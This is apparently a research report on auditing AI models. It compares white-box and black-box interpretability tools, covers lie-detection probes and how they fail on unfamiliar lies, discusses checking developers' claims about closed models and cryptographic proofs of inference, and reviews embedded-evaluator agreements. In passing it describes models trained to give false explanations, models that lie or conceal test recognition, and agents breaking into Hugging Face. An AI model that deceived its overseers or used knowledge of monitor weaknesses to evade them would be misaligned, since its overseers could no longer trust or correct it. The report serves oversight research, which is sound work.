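A white-box tool may appear useful only because nobody asked the model the right question. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by training 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. For example, a model might be given ten attributes of a car and decide whether to buy it, using a rule that depended on one to four of them. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation, and a third weren't trained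 to explain it.

An auditing agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the other 90. When models explained their decisions truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any white-box method. When they gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based methods improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably help.

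Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any white-box tool can add:

0 ≤ A(with tool) − A(without tool) ≤ √(I / 2)

Each A is the best accuracy anyone could achieve with the evidence available. I is the information that the tool's output adds about the model's next decision, beyond the transcript, the explanation and the new input, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If I is 0.02, the tool can improve accuracy by at most √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. If a truthful explanation is already enough to predict the decision with certainty, I is zero and no tool can improve accuracy.

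Gradients helped because they measure how strongly each attribute affects the decision. The other methods mostly reflected which attributes the prompt mentioned. If a prompt mentions a car's colour, latents for colour may well be active even when only horsepower affects the model's decision.

Both benchmarks may underestimate how useful SAEs are. They used SAEs that Goodfire had trained on the original Llama and Google on the original Gemma, before anyone planted a behaviour. A developer could train a new SAE on the suspect model itself, and it might represent the planted behaviour better.

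The planting can also distort the results. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, re-examined 80 of the Pando models and found that the training had damaged them. Their scores on a test of chat quality were 85.7% of the original model's, and their written reasoning differed noticeably from the original's. Retraining with a different method, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, repaired much of the damage.

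The models whose general abilities recovered most also tended to become easier to audit with the logit lens, a white-box tool that converts a layer's activations directly into likely next words. Tests on damaged models may therefore underrate this tool. Tests could also overrate it, because narrow training can leave obvious traces in the activations that a naturally occurring fault would not.

### Faults that nobody planted

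*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) avoided these problems by studying odd behaviour in ordinary models. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code that called a function with the values 10 and 2. In 26 of 30 attempts, it described the result as a number from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. The names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min", had misled it. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error once in 30 attempts.

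The researchers turned many such cases into a test. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated the chance that the change would alter the behaviour. In some runs it could also make up to five requests to a tool that read the model's activations. The tools were SAEs, Anthropic's NLAs and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations.

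None of the tools improved the predictions. The result was the same for a second target model and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Claude Fable 5 then searched overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool but found none.

The predictor did use what the tools provided. For the code error, the NLA described a random number "between min and max", which helped the predictor identify the misleading names. In other cases, the tools' outputs lacked the relevant information or misled the predictor. The outputs usually described the prompt feature and the behaviour, both already visible in the transcript, but almost never connected them. The NLA's output explicitly stated a cause for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the behaviour.

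This helps explain why similar tools had done better in auditing games. A planted fault often shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation. For example, if researchers train a model to keep a secret word, an auditor can look for active concepts that appear nowhere in the prompt. The cause of a natural fault is usually in the prompt itself, so it doesn't stand out.

The test excluded steering and other interventions, because changing the activations comes close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to predict. It also covered only behaviour that someone can explain by editing prompts. Developers use interpretability on harder questions that no prompt edit would settle, such as whether a model recognised a test without saying so. Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom work at Anthropic, still think the tools can be valuable there. But they recommend treating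 causal claims based on them as only suggestive, and they note that most case studies in system cards don't show how much a reader could have learned from the transcript alone.

### Access to activations without a dictionary

Much of this evidence counts against particular tools, not against access itself. The gradient methods that worked in Pando need the model's internals but don't need a dictionary, and neither do probes like the ones Google uses on Gemini. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that simple probes beat SAEs on a safety task.

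People usually defend dictionaries as tools for open-ended discovery. Training a probe requires labelled examples, so an auditor has to know what to look for, whereas an auditor with a dictionary may notice something nobody had thought of. The model that opposed AI regulation is a good example, although black-box tools found the same behaviour more often.

Karvonen and colleagues examined a similar defence of NLAs, that they help generate hypotheses even if their outputs aren't fully reliable. They took four published cases in which an NLA had suggested a cause for a model's behaviour, including the case where Claude answered English prompts in Russian. Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four from a description of the behaviour alone. This weakens the claim that the NLA was necessary, but a tool that makes one of several plausible guesses look more likely can still save an investigator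 time.

For a known type of fault, an outsider may need only activations and a few thousand labelled examples, not the expensive dictionaries. The probes that Goyal and colleagues used to detect lies had between about 1,200 and 30,000 parameters, while the published dictionary for one layer of Qwen3.5-27B has about 840 million.

### Trading access for data and computing power

In a November 2026 paper, Goyal and colleagues asked how much access an auditor needs and whether something else can replace it. They varied how much of the model the auditor could see, how many queries or examples the auditor had, and how large a probe the auditor could train. They tried each combination 64 times with different random starting points.

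In this study, an auditor starts with the model's answer, then gets its probabilities or raw score, then the hidden layer nearest the output, and so on back towards the input. The "first hidden layer" an auditor receives is therefore the last one the model computes. In the language models tested, it was 97% of the way through the network.

| Task | More access | More data | A larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
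| Estimate a fairness gap | Error fell by 0.01–0.03 | Error fell by 0.04–0.10 with larger probes | Error fell by 0.02–0.10 |
| Detect swapped answers | AUROC rose by about 0.19 | Helped up to about 100 queries per model | Helped little beyond the smallest probes |
| Detect lies | AUROC rose by 0.13 with the first hidden layer, and by 0.01 or less with each later one | AUROC rose by 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | AUROC rose by at most 0.035 with the most data |

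AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The fairness task used 1,650 small classifiers. The gap is the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. If it approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. The auditor can calculate this from the outputs alone, so they mainly need enough outputs. Access to the internals helped most when the auditor had plenty of data but only a small probe.

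In the second task, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues chose inputs that were similar to the original but led to the opposite prediction. An auditor who sees only the prediction cannot detect the swap, and the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 however much data or computing power the auditor had. On average, the raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC and the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, probably because it retains details of the input that later layers lose.

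In these tests the activations came from the substituted input, so they didn't match the query. A developer could also try to fabricate activations that match. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than changing an answer, and catching it would take a more sophisticated probe and many samples. The classifiers in both tasks were tiny, with five input numbers and three hidden layers, so the exact figures won't apply to a language model.

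The lie detection task did use language models, four open-weight ones with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Some were instructed to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. The probe read the question and the reply, but not those instructions. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers, it reached an AUROC of 0.90. With access to one hidden layer, it reached 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. More data could make up for much of the missing access, but on average not all of it.

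The benefit also depended on the model. Probes that used only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. Full access added 0.08 on Gemma and 0.21 on Mistral. Mistral was also the only model where deeper layers kept improving the score. Goyal and colleagues warn that a rule about access based on tests of one model may be wrong for another. Nobody has published the same comparison for a closed frontier model.

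### Unfamiliar kinds of lie

These results are for the kind of lie the probes were trained on. Goyal and colleagues also tested the probes on other kinds, including a model denying that it knew an answer and a model claiming the opposite of its usual description of itself. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on these other kinds.

More access didn't always improve detection. One test used a probe to detect when models under pressure to avoid harm chose a different answer from the one they gave in neutral conditions. The probe did best when it was given only the reply and a summary of its probabilities, and slightly worse as the researchers gave it access to hidden layers. With 3,000 training transcripts and full access, its AUROC was 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. Once the probe had access to hidden layers, more training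 data also tended to make transfer worse.

The likely reason is overfitting. Activations contain a lot of information, and some of it may reflect the instruction to deceive, which was present in the training examples but not in most other lies. A probe that learns to recognise the instruction will perform well on similar examples but poorly when a model lies for another reason. However, a larger probe improved performance on unfamiliar lies slightly, by 0.03 on average.

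Brundage and colleagues recommend making an auditor's access proportional to the scope of the audit and the confidence it is meant to provide. Goyal and colleagues argue that rules should also specify the auditor's data and computing power, because more of one resource can sometimes make up for less of another. For a fairness audit, a developer might reasonably offer more queries instead of access to activations. An auditor looking for concealed deception would want access to at least one hidden layer and examples of many kinds of lies, but might still miss a kind of lie that the examples don't cover.

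## Can outsiders check an interpretability claim about a closed model?

An auditor who investigates a model directly can judge the evidence as it comes in, but a reader of a system card has to judge evidence that the developer collected, using tools and activations that the developer keeps private. Many of the claims in system cards take the form "latent L represents concept C and drives behaviour B in model M".

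Anthropic made a well-known interpretability claim about a closed model in 2025. Jack Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line about a man who grabs a carrot, and Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Using a private cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents, the team found that latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. When they suppressed these latents at the line break and strengthened one for "green", the ending changed. The same intervention elsewhere in the prompt had no effect. They concluded that Claude had planned its rhyme.

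Anthropic owns both the model and the dictionary. Jacopin (2026) points out in *Planning or Improvisation?* that nobody outside the company has checked the result from start to finish.

### Four claims in one

The rhyming result depends on four separate claims: the latent exists, its label is right, its effect is causal, and the example is typical.

For the first, the latent should correspond to something in the model. Its presence in a dictionary doesn't show this, because the direction could be an accident of the dictionary's training. One test is to train more dictionaries from different random starting values and see whether the same direction appears in them.

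As with the "Henri" latent on Neuronpedia, testing the label means trying new text that includes near misses, here "hare", "bunny" and "rabid".

Testing the causal claim requires an intervention, such as steering the model with the latent. A large enough disturbance can change almost any output, so steering with the latent should have more effect than steering equally strongly in a random direction.

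To find out whether an example is typical, researchers have to repeat the experiment on cases they chose before seeing the results. Anthropic did some of this with a random sample of 25 poems. Strengthening a latent for a planned word made Claude end the line with that word 70% of the time, though with so few poems the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 84%. The team also found latents for planned words in only about half the poems. They suggested that either the dictionary was incomplete or Claude doesn't always plan. Only someone with access to the model could find out which explanation is right.

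| Claim | Evidence that would test it | What the developer holds | What outsiders have |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latent exists | Dictionaries trained from several random starts | Activations and dictionaries | Usually nothing |
| The label is right | The latent's activity on new text, including near misses | The latent's value on any text | Selected example passages |
| The effect is causal | Interventions, compared with random ones of equal strength | The ability to change activations | The model's ordinary behaviour |
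| The example is typical | Results on a random sample, including failures | Every case the team tried | The cases the team published |

Outsiders can contribute most to the last of these. Anyone who can send prompts to a model can count how often it produces a rhyme or hedges an answer, but not how often a particular latent caused it to do so.

### Repeating the rhyming experiment on open models

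Outsiders can try the same experiment on an open model. Circuit-tracer, a free software library, traces circuits in open models with the method Anthropic developed for Claude. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used it to look for planning in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The study isn't fully independent, because Ameisen works at Anthropic and Hanna did the work on an Anthropic fellowship. But others can repeat it because the models, transcoders and code are public.

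In the study, a model counts as planning only if its internal representation of a future word both causes it to write that word and shapes the words that come before it. The simplest test used the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is planning to write "accountant" should first write "an". The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, while the two smallest models always wrote "a".

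In the larger models, latents for "accountant" were active before the article. Setting latents like these to zero made the models worse at choosing "an". Strengthening them fivefold fixed many of the models' mistakes, while strengthening random latents did not. This is good evidence that the latents caused the choice.

Hanna and Ameisen got a weaker result with couplets. They tested 985 opening lines, and the larger models rhymed more than half the time. The models often identified the rhyme in advance but seldom planned far ahead, and even the large ones didn't build the line around a chosen word as Claude apparently had. Jacopin cites the paper as a reproduction of rhyme planning, but the paper's conclusion about couplets is more cautious.

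Jacopin's September 2026 test was closer to Anthropic's original intervention. It used four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, six public cross-layer transcoders and one consumer graphics card. Like Anthropic, Jacopin suppressed the latents for the expected rhyme, strengthened a latent for a different rhyme, and tried this at every position in the prompt.

In Claude, the effect was concentrated at the line break. In the open models it was also concentrated at a single position, but this was almost always the last token before the rhyme, where the intervention can directly change which word comes next. A model could behave this way without planning anything. In five of the seven combinations of model, dictionary and rhyme, the effect was also too small to change the text the model would normally write.

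Jacopin then intervened at the line break and let the models write the whole line. In 703 of 720 samples, the strengthened word became the first word of the line, and the rhyme at the end stayed the same. So the intervention was strong enough to change what the models wrote, but it changed only the next word.

Anthropic's finding may still be true of Claude. Jacopin calls the result "a boundary condition rather than a refutation", and there are several possible reasons for the difference:

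- The open models may be too small to plan a rhyme.
- Their dictionaries may be too small to include a latent for the plan. Anthropic's had between ten and two thousand times as many latents.
- Jacopin looked for latents that directly make a rhyming word more likely, while Anthropic worked backwards from a finished line. Jacopin's method could miss latents that represent a plan in some other way.
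- Anthropic didn't publish how strongly it changed the latents, so Jacopin had to try eight different strengths.

Another test makes the first explanation more likely. Jacopin replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. This test doesn't depend on a dictionary or on finding the right latents. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. If these small models had stored a plan at the line break, the replacement should have changed far more rhymes.

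### A finding that outsiders did repeat

Outsiders have had more success checking Anthropic's work on introspection. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes concept injection, in which researchers add the activation pattern for a concept to a model's activations, then ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. The concept doesn't appear in the prompt, so the model can't get it from the text. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected about 20% of injections with almost no false alarms.

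That paper also lists several replications. Vogel repeated the detection result on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found the effect in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a stricter test, in which the researchers injected the concept only while the model processed the first turn of the conversation, so the injection had stopped before the model answered. They also found signs of the same ability in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B.

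Some details differed between models. A document about introspection improved Qwen 32B's accuracy, but the same kind of document reduced Llama's from 75.2% to 37.9%. Because a result can reverse between two open models, outsiders can't assume that such details from either one apply to Claude.

Researchers also disagree about what the detections mean. An injection might just make the model more likely to answer "yes", although Godet found that detection stayed above chance on a task without yes-or-no answers. Lederman and Mahowald reproduced the effect on open models and investigated whether the models were only detecting that the text looked unlikely given their altered activations. Open models make such disputes possible because critics can run the experiments they think the original team should have run.

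These replications support the method and make it more plausible that Claude has the same ability, but they don't confirm the 20% figure. Rivera and Africa lightly fine-tuned a model to detect up to 95.5% of injections, so the rate depends heavily on training. Similarly, finding a "rabbit" latent in Qwen would show that such latents can exist, but it wouldn't confirm Anthropic's claim about Claude, which has different weights and a different dictionary. Anthropic could still have mislabelled its own latent.

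### Two dictionaries for the same model

Some claims would be hard to settle even if Anthropic published everything, because two sparse autoencoder (SAE) dictionaries trained on the same model can contain different directions. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) trained SAEs on the small open model Pythia-70M from six random starting points. Only 20% of the directions in one dictionary matched a single direction in another. The rest corresponded to combinations of several directions.

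Li also compared attribution graphs, which estimate how much each latent in one layer affects each latent in the next. Combinations of one dictionary's directions could reproduce 85% of another's graph (measured by squared size). That share fell to 47% when Li kept only the latents active in the first dictionary. Most of the missing part came from latents just below the cutoff for being active.

So the two dictionaries contained much of the same information about the model but divided it up differently. This is reassuring if the question is whether the model represents a concept at all, but more worrying when a system card names one latent as the cause of a behaviour, because a second training run might have produced three latents that share that role, or left the most important one just below the cutoff. Pythia-70M is tiny, and the problem may be larger or smaller in Claude. Anthropic could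 measure it by training a second dictionary and reporting which of its published latents reappear.

### Why a broad label can get a high score

Because the usual scoring test picks its inactive passages at random, it can miss a label that is far too broad.

Suppose a latent activates only on deadlines in contracts, but its label is "legal text". A scoring model uses the label to predict which of 100 passages activate the latent. Fifty do, and the other 50 are random passages that don't. The model gets the first 50 right because they are all legal text. If two of the random passages are also legal text, it gets those two wrong and the other 48 right. The label scores 98%, even though the latent doesn't activate on most legal text. If all the passages came from contracts and half mentioned deadlines, the same label would score 50%, no better than guessing.

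Labels in system cards can also mislead. A latent labelled "strategic manipulation", like one that Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview, might respond to any discussion of manipulation, including a novel or a warning about fraud. If so, its activity would be much weaker evidence about what the model intends. To check, readers would need its values both on passages that only discuss manipulation and on passages where the model is manipulating someone.

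### Dictionaries with random parts

High scores may also be weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions trained under deliberate restrictions. In the most successful restricted version, each latent began with a random direction and had to stay close to it throughout training. The main comparison used Gemma 2 2B.

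| Test | Ordinary SAE | SAE kept near random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The goal of the last test is, for example, to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. The restricted SAE did as well as the ordinary one. A dictionary with tens of thousands of latents will contain some that match a given concept by chance, which helps explain the good scores.

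The restricted SAE still had considerable room to learn, because its directions could turn up to about 37 degrees from where they started. Versions with fully fixed parts did worse. The editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62 when the decoder's directions couldn't move at all. Only about 30% of latents had labels with scores above 0.7 when Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder instead. Training clearly improves a dictionary, but the standard tests barely distinguish full training from training that keeps every latent near a random direction.

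In a second experiment, the researchers built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of SAE to recover them. In the more realistic version, some directions were much more common than others. Three of the four types explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the directions. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four mainly found the most common directions. This is a problem for safety work, where the concepts that matter most may be rare. But the artificial directions occurred independently, unlike concepts in real text.

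Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and they didn't test transcoders. They suggest that researchers report the scores of partly random dictionaries alongside those of real ones. A developer could do this for a closed model without revealing its weights.

### When a graph gets the effect wrong

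Attribution graphs can also mislead about causes. They use measurements taken before a latent is changed to estimate the effect of changing it. This relies on the assumption that the same latents will stay active afterwards. Li found that this assumption usually fails for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active. Across five public pairs of these SAEs, switching off one latent changed which latents were active in the next layer in 74–89% of cases.

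For one pair on Pythia-70M, the standard graph's median error was 0.739, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is the error from predicting no change. Li's corrected version, the margin graph, also predicts which latents will switch on or off, and it reduced the error to 0.121. The standard graph's error was only 0.075 on an SAE without a fixed number of active latents, so the problem depends on the SAE's design.

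The corrected graph was better at predicting latents but worse at predicting what the model would write. On a test of subject–verb agreement, its average error was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. Latents that switch on or off make the change look larger than it is, but changes in the part of the activations the SAE can't reconstruct cancel out the excess.

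A researcher with the model can avoid this problem by making the change and running the model again. Li did this for 48 interventions on one token in about 3 milliseconds, less than a third of the time needed for the margin graph. Readers of Anthropic's finished graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku have to rely on the interventions Anthropic chose to report.

### Asking the developer to run a test

A developer could let outsiders test its claims without giving them the weights. The simplest way is to run tests that the outsiders design. For example, an outsider could send 200 passages, some about the concept that a latent is claimed to represent, some near misses and some unrelated, and ask for the latent's value on each.

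This would cost very little. If each passage has 100 tokens, the model would process 20,000 tokens in total. At the speed Goodfire reached with Kimi K2 Thinking, that takes about a second and a half on one server, so almost all the cost would be staff time.

This kind of test could reveal an honest mistake, such as a label that is too broad. It wouldn't catch a dishonest developer, who could read the passages and invent values that fit the label. A developer could also run the wrong version of the model by accident. Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the dictionary beforehand would keep the developer from changing it after seeing the questions, but wouldn't prove that the reported values came from that dictionary.

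Remote execution, which NDIF already provides for open models, gives outsiders more control. For a closed model, their program would run on the developer's machines and return only results that both sides had agreed to release. These might be one latent's value for each token instead of thousands of activations. The program could also train a second dictionary and return only a similarity score between the original latent and its closest match in that dictionary.

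Auditors may also have secrets to protect, such as their test questions. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting organised by the research nonprofits FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, describes a talk by Koen van der Veen of OpenMined on audits in which neither side sees the other's material. Such an audit needs close to the same amount of computing as an ordinary run, but someone also has to build the system and check what the results might leak. The auditor still has to trust that the developer ran the program on the right model and didn't alter the results.

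### Secure hardware and recomputation

Secure hardware can provide some of that assurance. Some processors and AI chips can sign a statement that a particular program and model are running in a protected environment. If the program calculates a latent's value, the outsider can use the signed statement to check that nobody replaced the program or the model.

The outsider then has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the way it manages its cryptographic keys. The AViD summary adds that current systems offer limited protection against physical tampering, and the developer usually controls the building that houses the chips. Current systems are also generally impractical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory. The summary doesn't estimate the cost of overcoming this.

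Another method is to repeat the computation on a trusted copy of the model and compare the results. This is difficult because the same model can produce slightly different numbers on different runs, even just from adding numbers in a different order. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues developed Token-DiFR, which compares the tokens a provider returns with the predictions of a trusted copy to distinguish these harmless differences from errors or tampering.

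Recomputation takes about as much compute as running the model again, or less, since the trusted copy can process the existing reply instead of generating it. For a closed model, however, someone other than the developer has to hold that copy, and they could also read its activations and test the interpretability claim directly.

### Proving which model produced an answer

A cryptographic proof can avoid both the trusted chip and the trusted copy. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with researchers from the Swiss university EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. It works in three steps:

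1. The developer publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fits only one exact set of weights.
2. For each reply, the developer produces a proof that the committed weights generated it.
3. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary processor. The proof reveals nothing about the weights.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. On one H100 GPU, FlashProve produces proofs for about 110 tokens a second. The only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

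Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports the other time and storage requirements. The commitment takes about 39 minutes to make and covers roughly 16 million requests. Each proof is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check. Generating a proof takes about 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

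That would be affordable for an audit, though very expensive for a service with millions of users. Proving 1,000 requests of 1,024 tokens each would take about 2.6 GPU-hours, or less than $8 at $2.95 an hour. Checking the proofs one after another would take just under five hours. The prover's work depends mainly on how many parameters the model uses for each token, so proofs for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which uses 49 billion, might cost about three times as much.

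Transcript length is a bigger obstacle. The prototype can handle only 1,024 tokens per request (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*), and audits of AI agents can involve much longer transcripts. Anthropic also used a compressed version of Maverick with 4-bit weights, so a developer that serves a less compressed version would have to prove a different computation.

Proofs that are faster to produce give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that checks only selected parts of the computation, which cuts the time to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds. The paper tests the method on Llama 2 7B. A spot check may be enough to discourage cheating, but it could miss a change in a part it doesn't examine.

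### What a valid proof leaves open

FlashProve proves that a fixed set of weights produced a reply, but not that customers are using the same weights. A dishonest developer could commit to one model for an audit and serve customers a different one.

Random checks could catch this. FlashProve generates proofs after the model has answered, so an auditor could collect ordinary customers' replies and then ask for proofs of a random sample. If 5% of the replies came from a different model, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them with probability

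1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

This works only if the developer keeps enough information about every reply to prove it later. Refusing to provide a proof would then count against the developer.

The software could also contain mistakes. Anthropic used the proof-checking language Lean to prove that the protocol is secure, but Pogorelec reports that the company doesn't promise that its paper, the Lean version and the working code all match. Someone has to compare them by hand. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress".

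FlashProve's main limitation for interpretability is that it covers the model's reply but not the activations or dictionary behind a claim. Extending it to cover these should be possible in principle, because an SAE's encoder is simple compared with the model. A developer could commit to both the model and the dictionary, then prove that a latent had a certain value on an outsider's passage. This would prevent the developer from inventing values or substituting those from another input, as in Goyal and colleagues' experiment on swapped answers.

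| Method | What it can establish | Cost for a large model | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer runs submitted tests | Whether a label fits new text, if the developer is honest | Seconds of computing, plus staff time | Invented values; the wrong model |
| Remote execution with limited outputs | The result of the outsider's own analysis, if the developer is honest | About the same as an ordinary run, plus engineering | Altered results; the wrong model |
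| Secure hardware | That a particular program and model ran | Impractical for the largest models | Physical tampering; a flaw in the chip |
| Recomputation | That a trusted copy gives matching output | About one extra run | The copy may differ from the public model |
| FlashProve | That committed weights produced a reply | About 72–94 times normal GPU time | A different model for customers; software errors |

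Even a valid proof of a latent's value would not show that its label is correct. A developer could also train 20 dictionaries and commit to the one whose latents best support its argument. Since dictionaries vary with their random starting values, this could make a weak finding look convincing. An outsider could prevent this by choosing the starting values and test passages after the developer has committed to the model. An assessor working inside the company could do the same with direct access to the model and no cryptography.

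## On what terms do developers let outside researchers in?

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced programmes for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work in a developer's offices and on its systems under an agreement. They can check interpretability claims only if the agreement covers activations. Of the five main agreements so far, only Goodfire's with OpenAI clearly covers the study of model internals.

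Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators deeper access after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, pledged "employee-like access" in September, and OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, soon made a similar promise. On 15 October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

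On 16 November, OpenAI named four partners in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce. Apollo Research studies whether models secretly work against their developers, and Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that builds tools for examining AI behaviour.

### The five agreements

Apollo Research published some of its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce published some of its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of all four partnerships. In the table, a dash marks a term that is unclear.

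| Assessor | Length | Scope | Activations or interpretability tools | Who may publish | Redaction rights | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | – | Risk assessments | Not stated; METR can use internal tools | METR | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require redactions in narrow categories | None for the assessment METR published in November; free tokens |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Whether models subvert their developer's controls, and whether anyone would notice | Not stated | Apollo, in two reports | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | – |
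| Goodfire at OpenAI | – | Monitoring and debugging training runs; alignment | Yes, using Goodfire's own platform | Goodfire, as the work progresses | OpenAI can redact confidential information | – |
| METR at OpenAI | – | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Not stated | METR | OpenAI can redact confidential information | – |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Not stated | Transluce, except for results on internal-only models | OpenAI can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information | None; OpenAI covers computing costs |

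"Not stated" doesn't mean the developer has refused. OpenAI says assessors get some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. Its list includes model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and documentation, but not activations. Assessors can record activations if they can load a checkpoint and run their own code on it, but not if they can only send it prompts. OpenAI's description of METR's work mentions "sampling" checkpoints, which usually means generating text from them.

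Transluce's terms are more specific. Its staff will see the raw chains of thought of a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They will also see many old transcripts, along with some of OpenAI's internal tests and the documents in which it argues that its models are safe. Unless OpenAI also shares activations, this is black-box access to the models, with a lot of information about how OpenAI tests them. Transluce can use some of its own tools, but any that read activations would need more access than it describes.

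Transluce can request more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions, so the public should find out if OpenAI refuses a request for activations.

METR's agreement with Anthropic is harder to interpret. "Employee-like" access could include the interpretability tools that Anthropic uses for its system cards, but a company needn't give every employee access to the internals of its strongest models. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which both have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

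The agreements also differ in how much work they fund or allow. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, or about 100 person-weeks if all of them work full-time. Transluce has six weeks for its pilot, which it calls a first step. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot in early 2027 with a fuller assessment and deeper access, but they haven't settled the details.

### Is Goodfire an assessor or a contractor?

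Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI and analyse its models' internals with the company's own platform. They aim to monitor training runs, find out what goes wrong in them and improve alignment. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy, thinks this "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI".

The description of the work supports him. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, whereas an auditor's main job is to reach conclusions for people who can't see the evidence. Apollo must test four claims and publish two reports on its methods, conclusions and limitations. Goodfire will publish what it learns as the collaboration progresses, which leaves much more room to decide what the public is told. Goodfire will also rely on its own platform, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the platform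 works.

Goodfire's business ties complicate things further. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times during the summer, while their staff were trying to understand the company's security breaches. Goodfire reportedly turned down a sale because it thought it could be more valuable without one, which suggests it isn't simply trying to please a buyer. But it could receive another offer of this size, and a harsh public report might make that less likely.

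Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, has invested in Goodfire. This could make Goodfire less dependent on OpenAI, but it also gives one of Goodfire's backers an interest in what Goodfire finds at OpenAI. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Anthropic's investment doesn't conflict with the first condition, since Goodfire is assessing OpenAI. Whether Goodfire meets the second depends partly on what OpenAI pays it, which is unclear.

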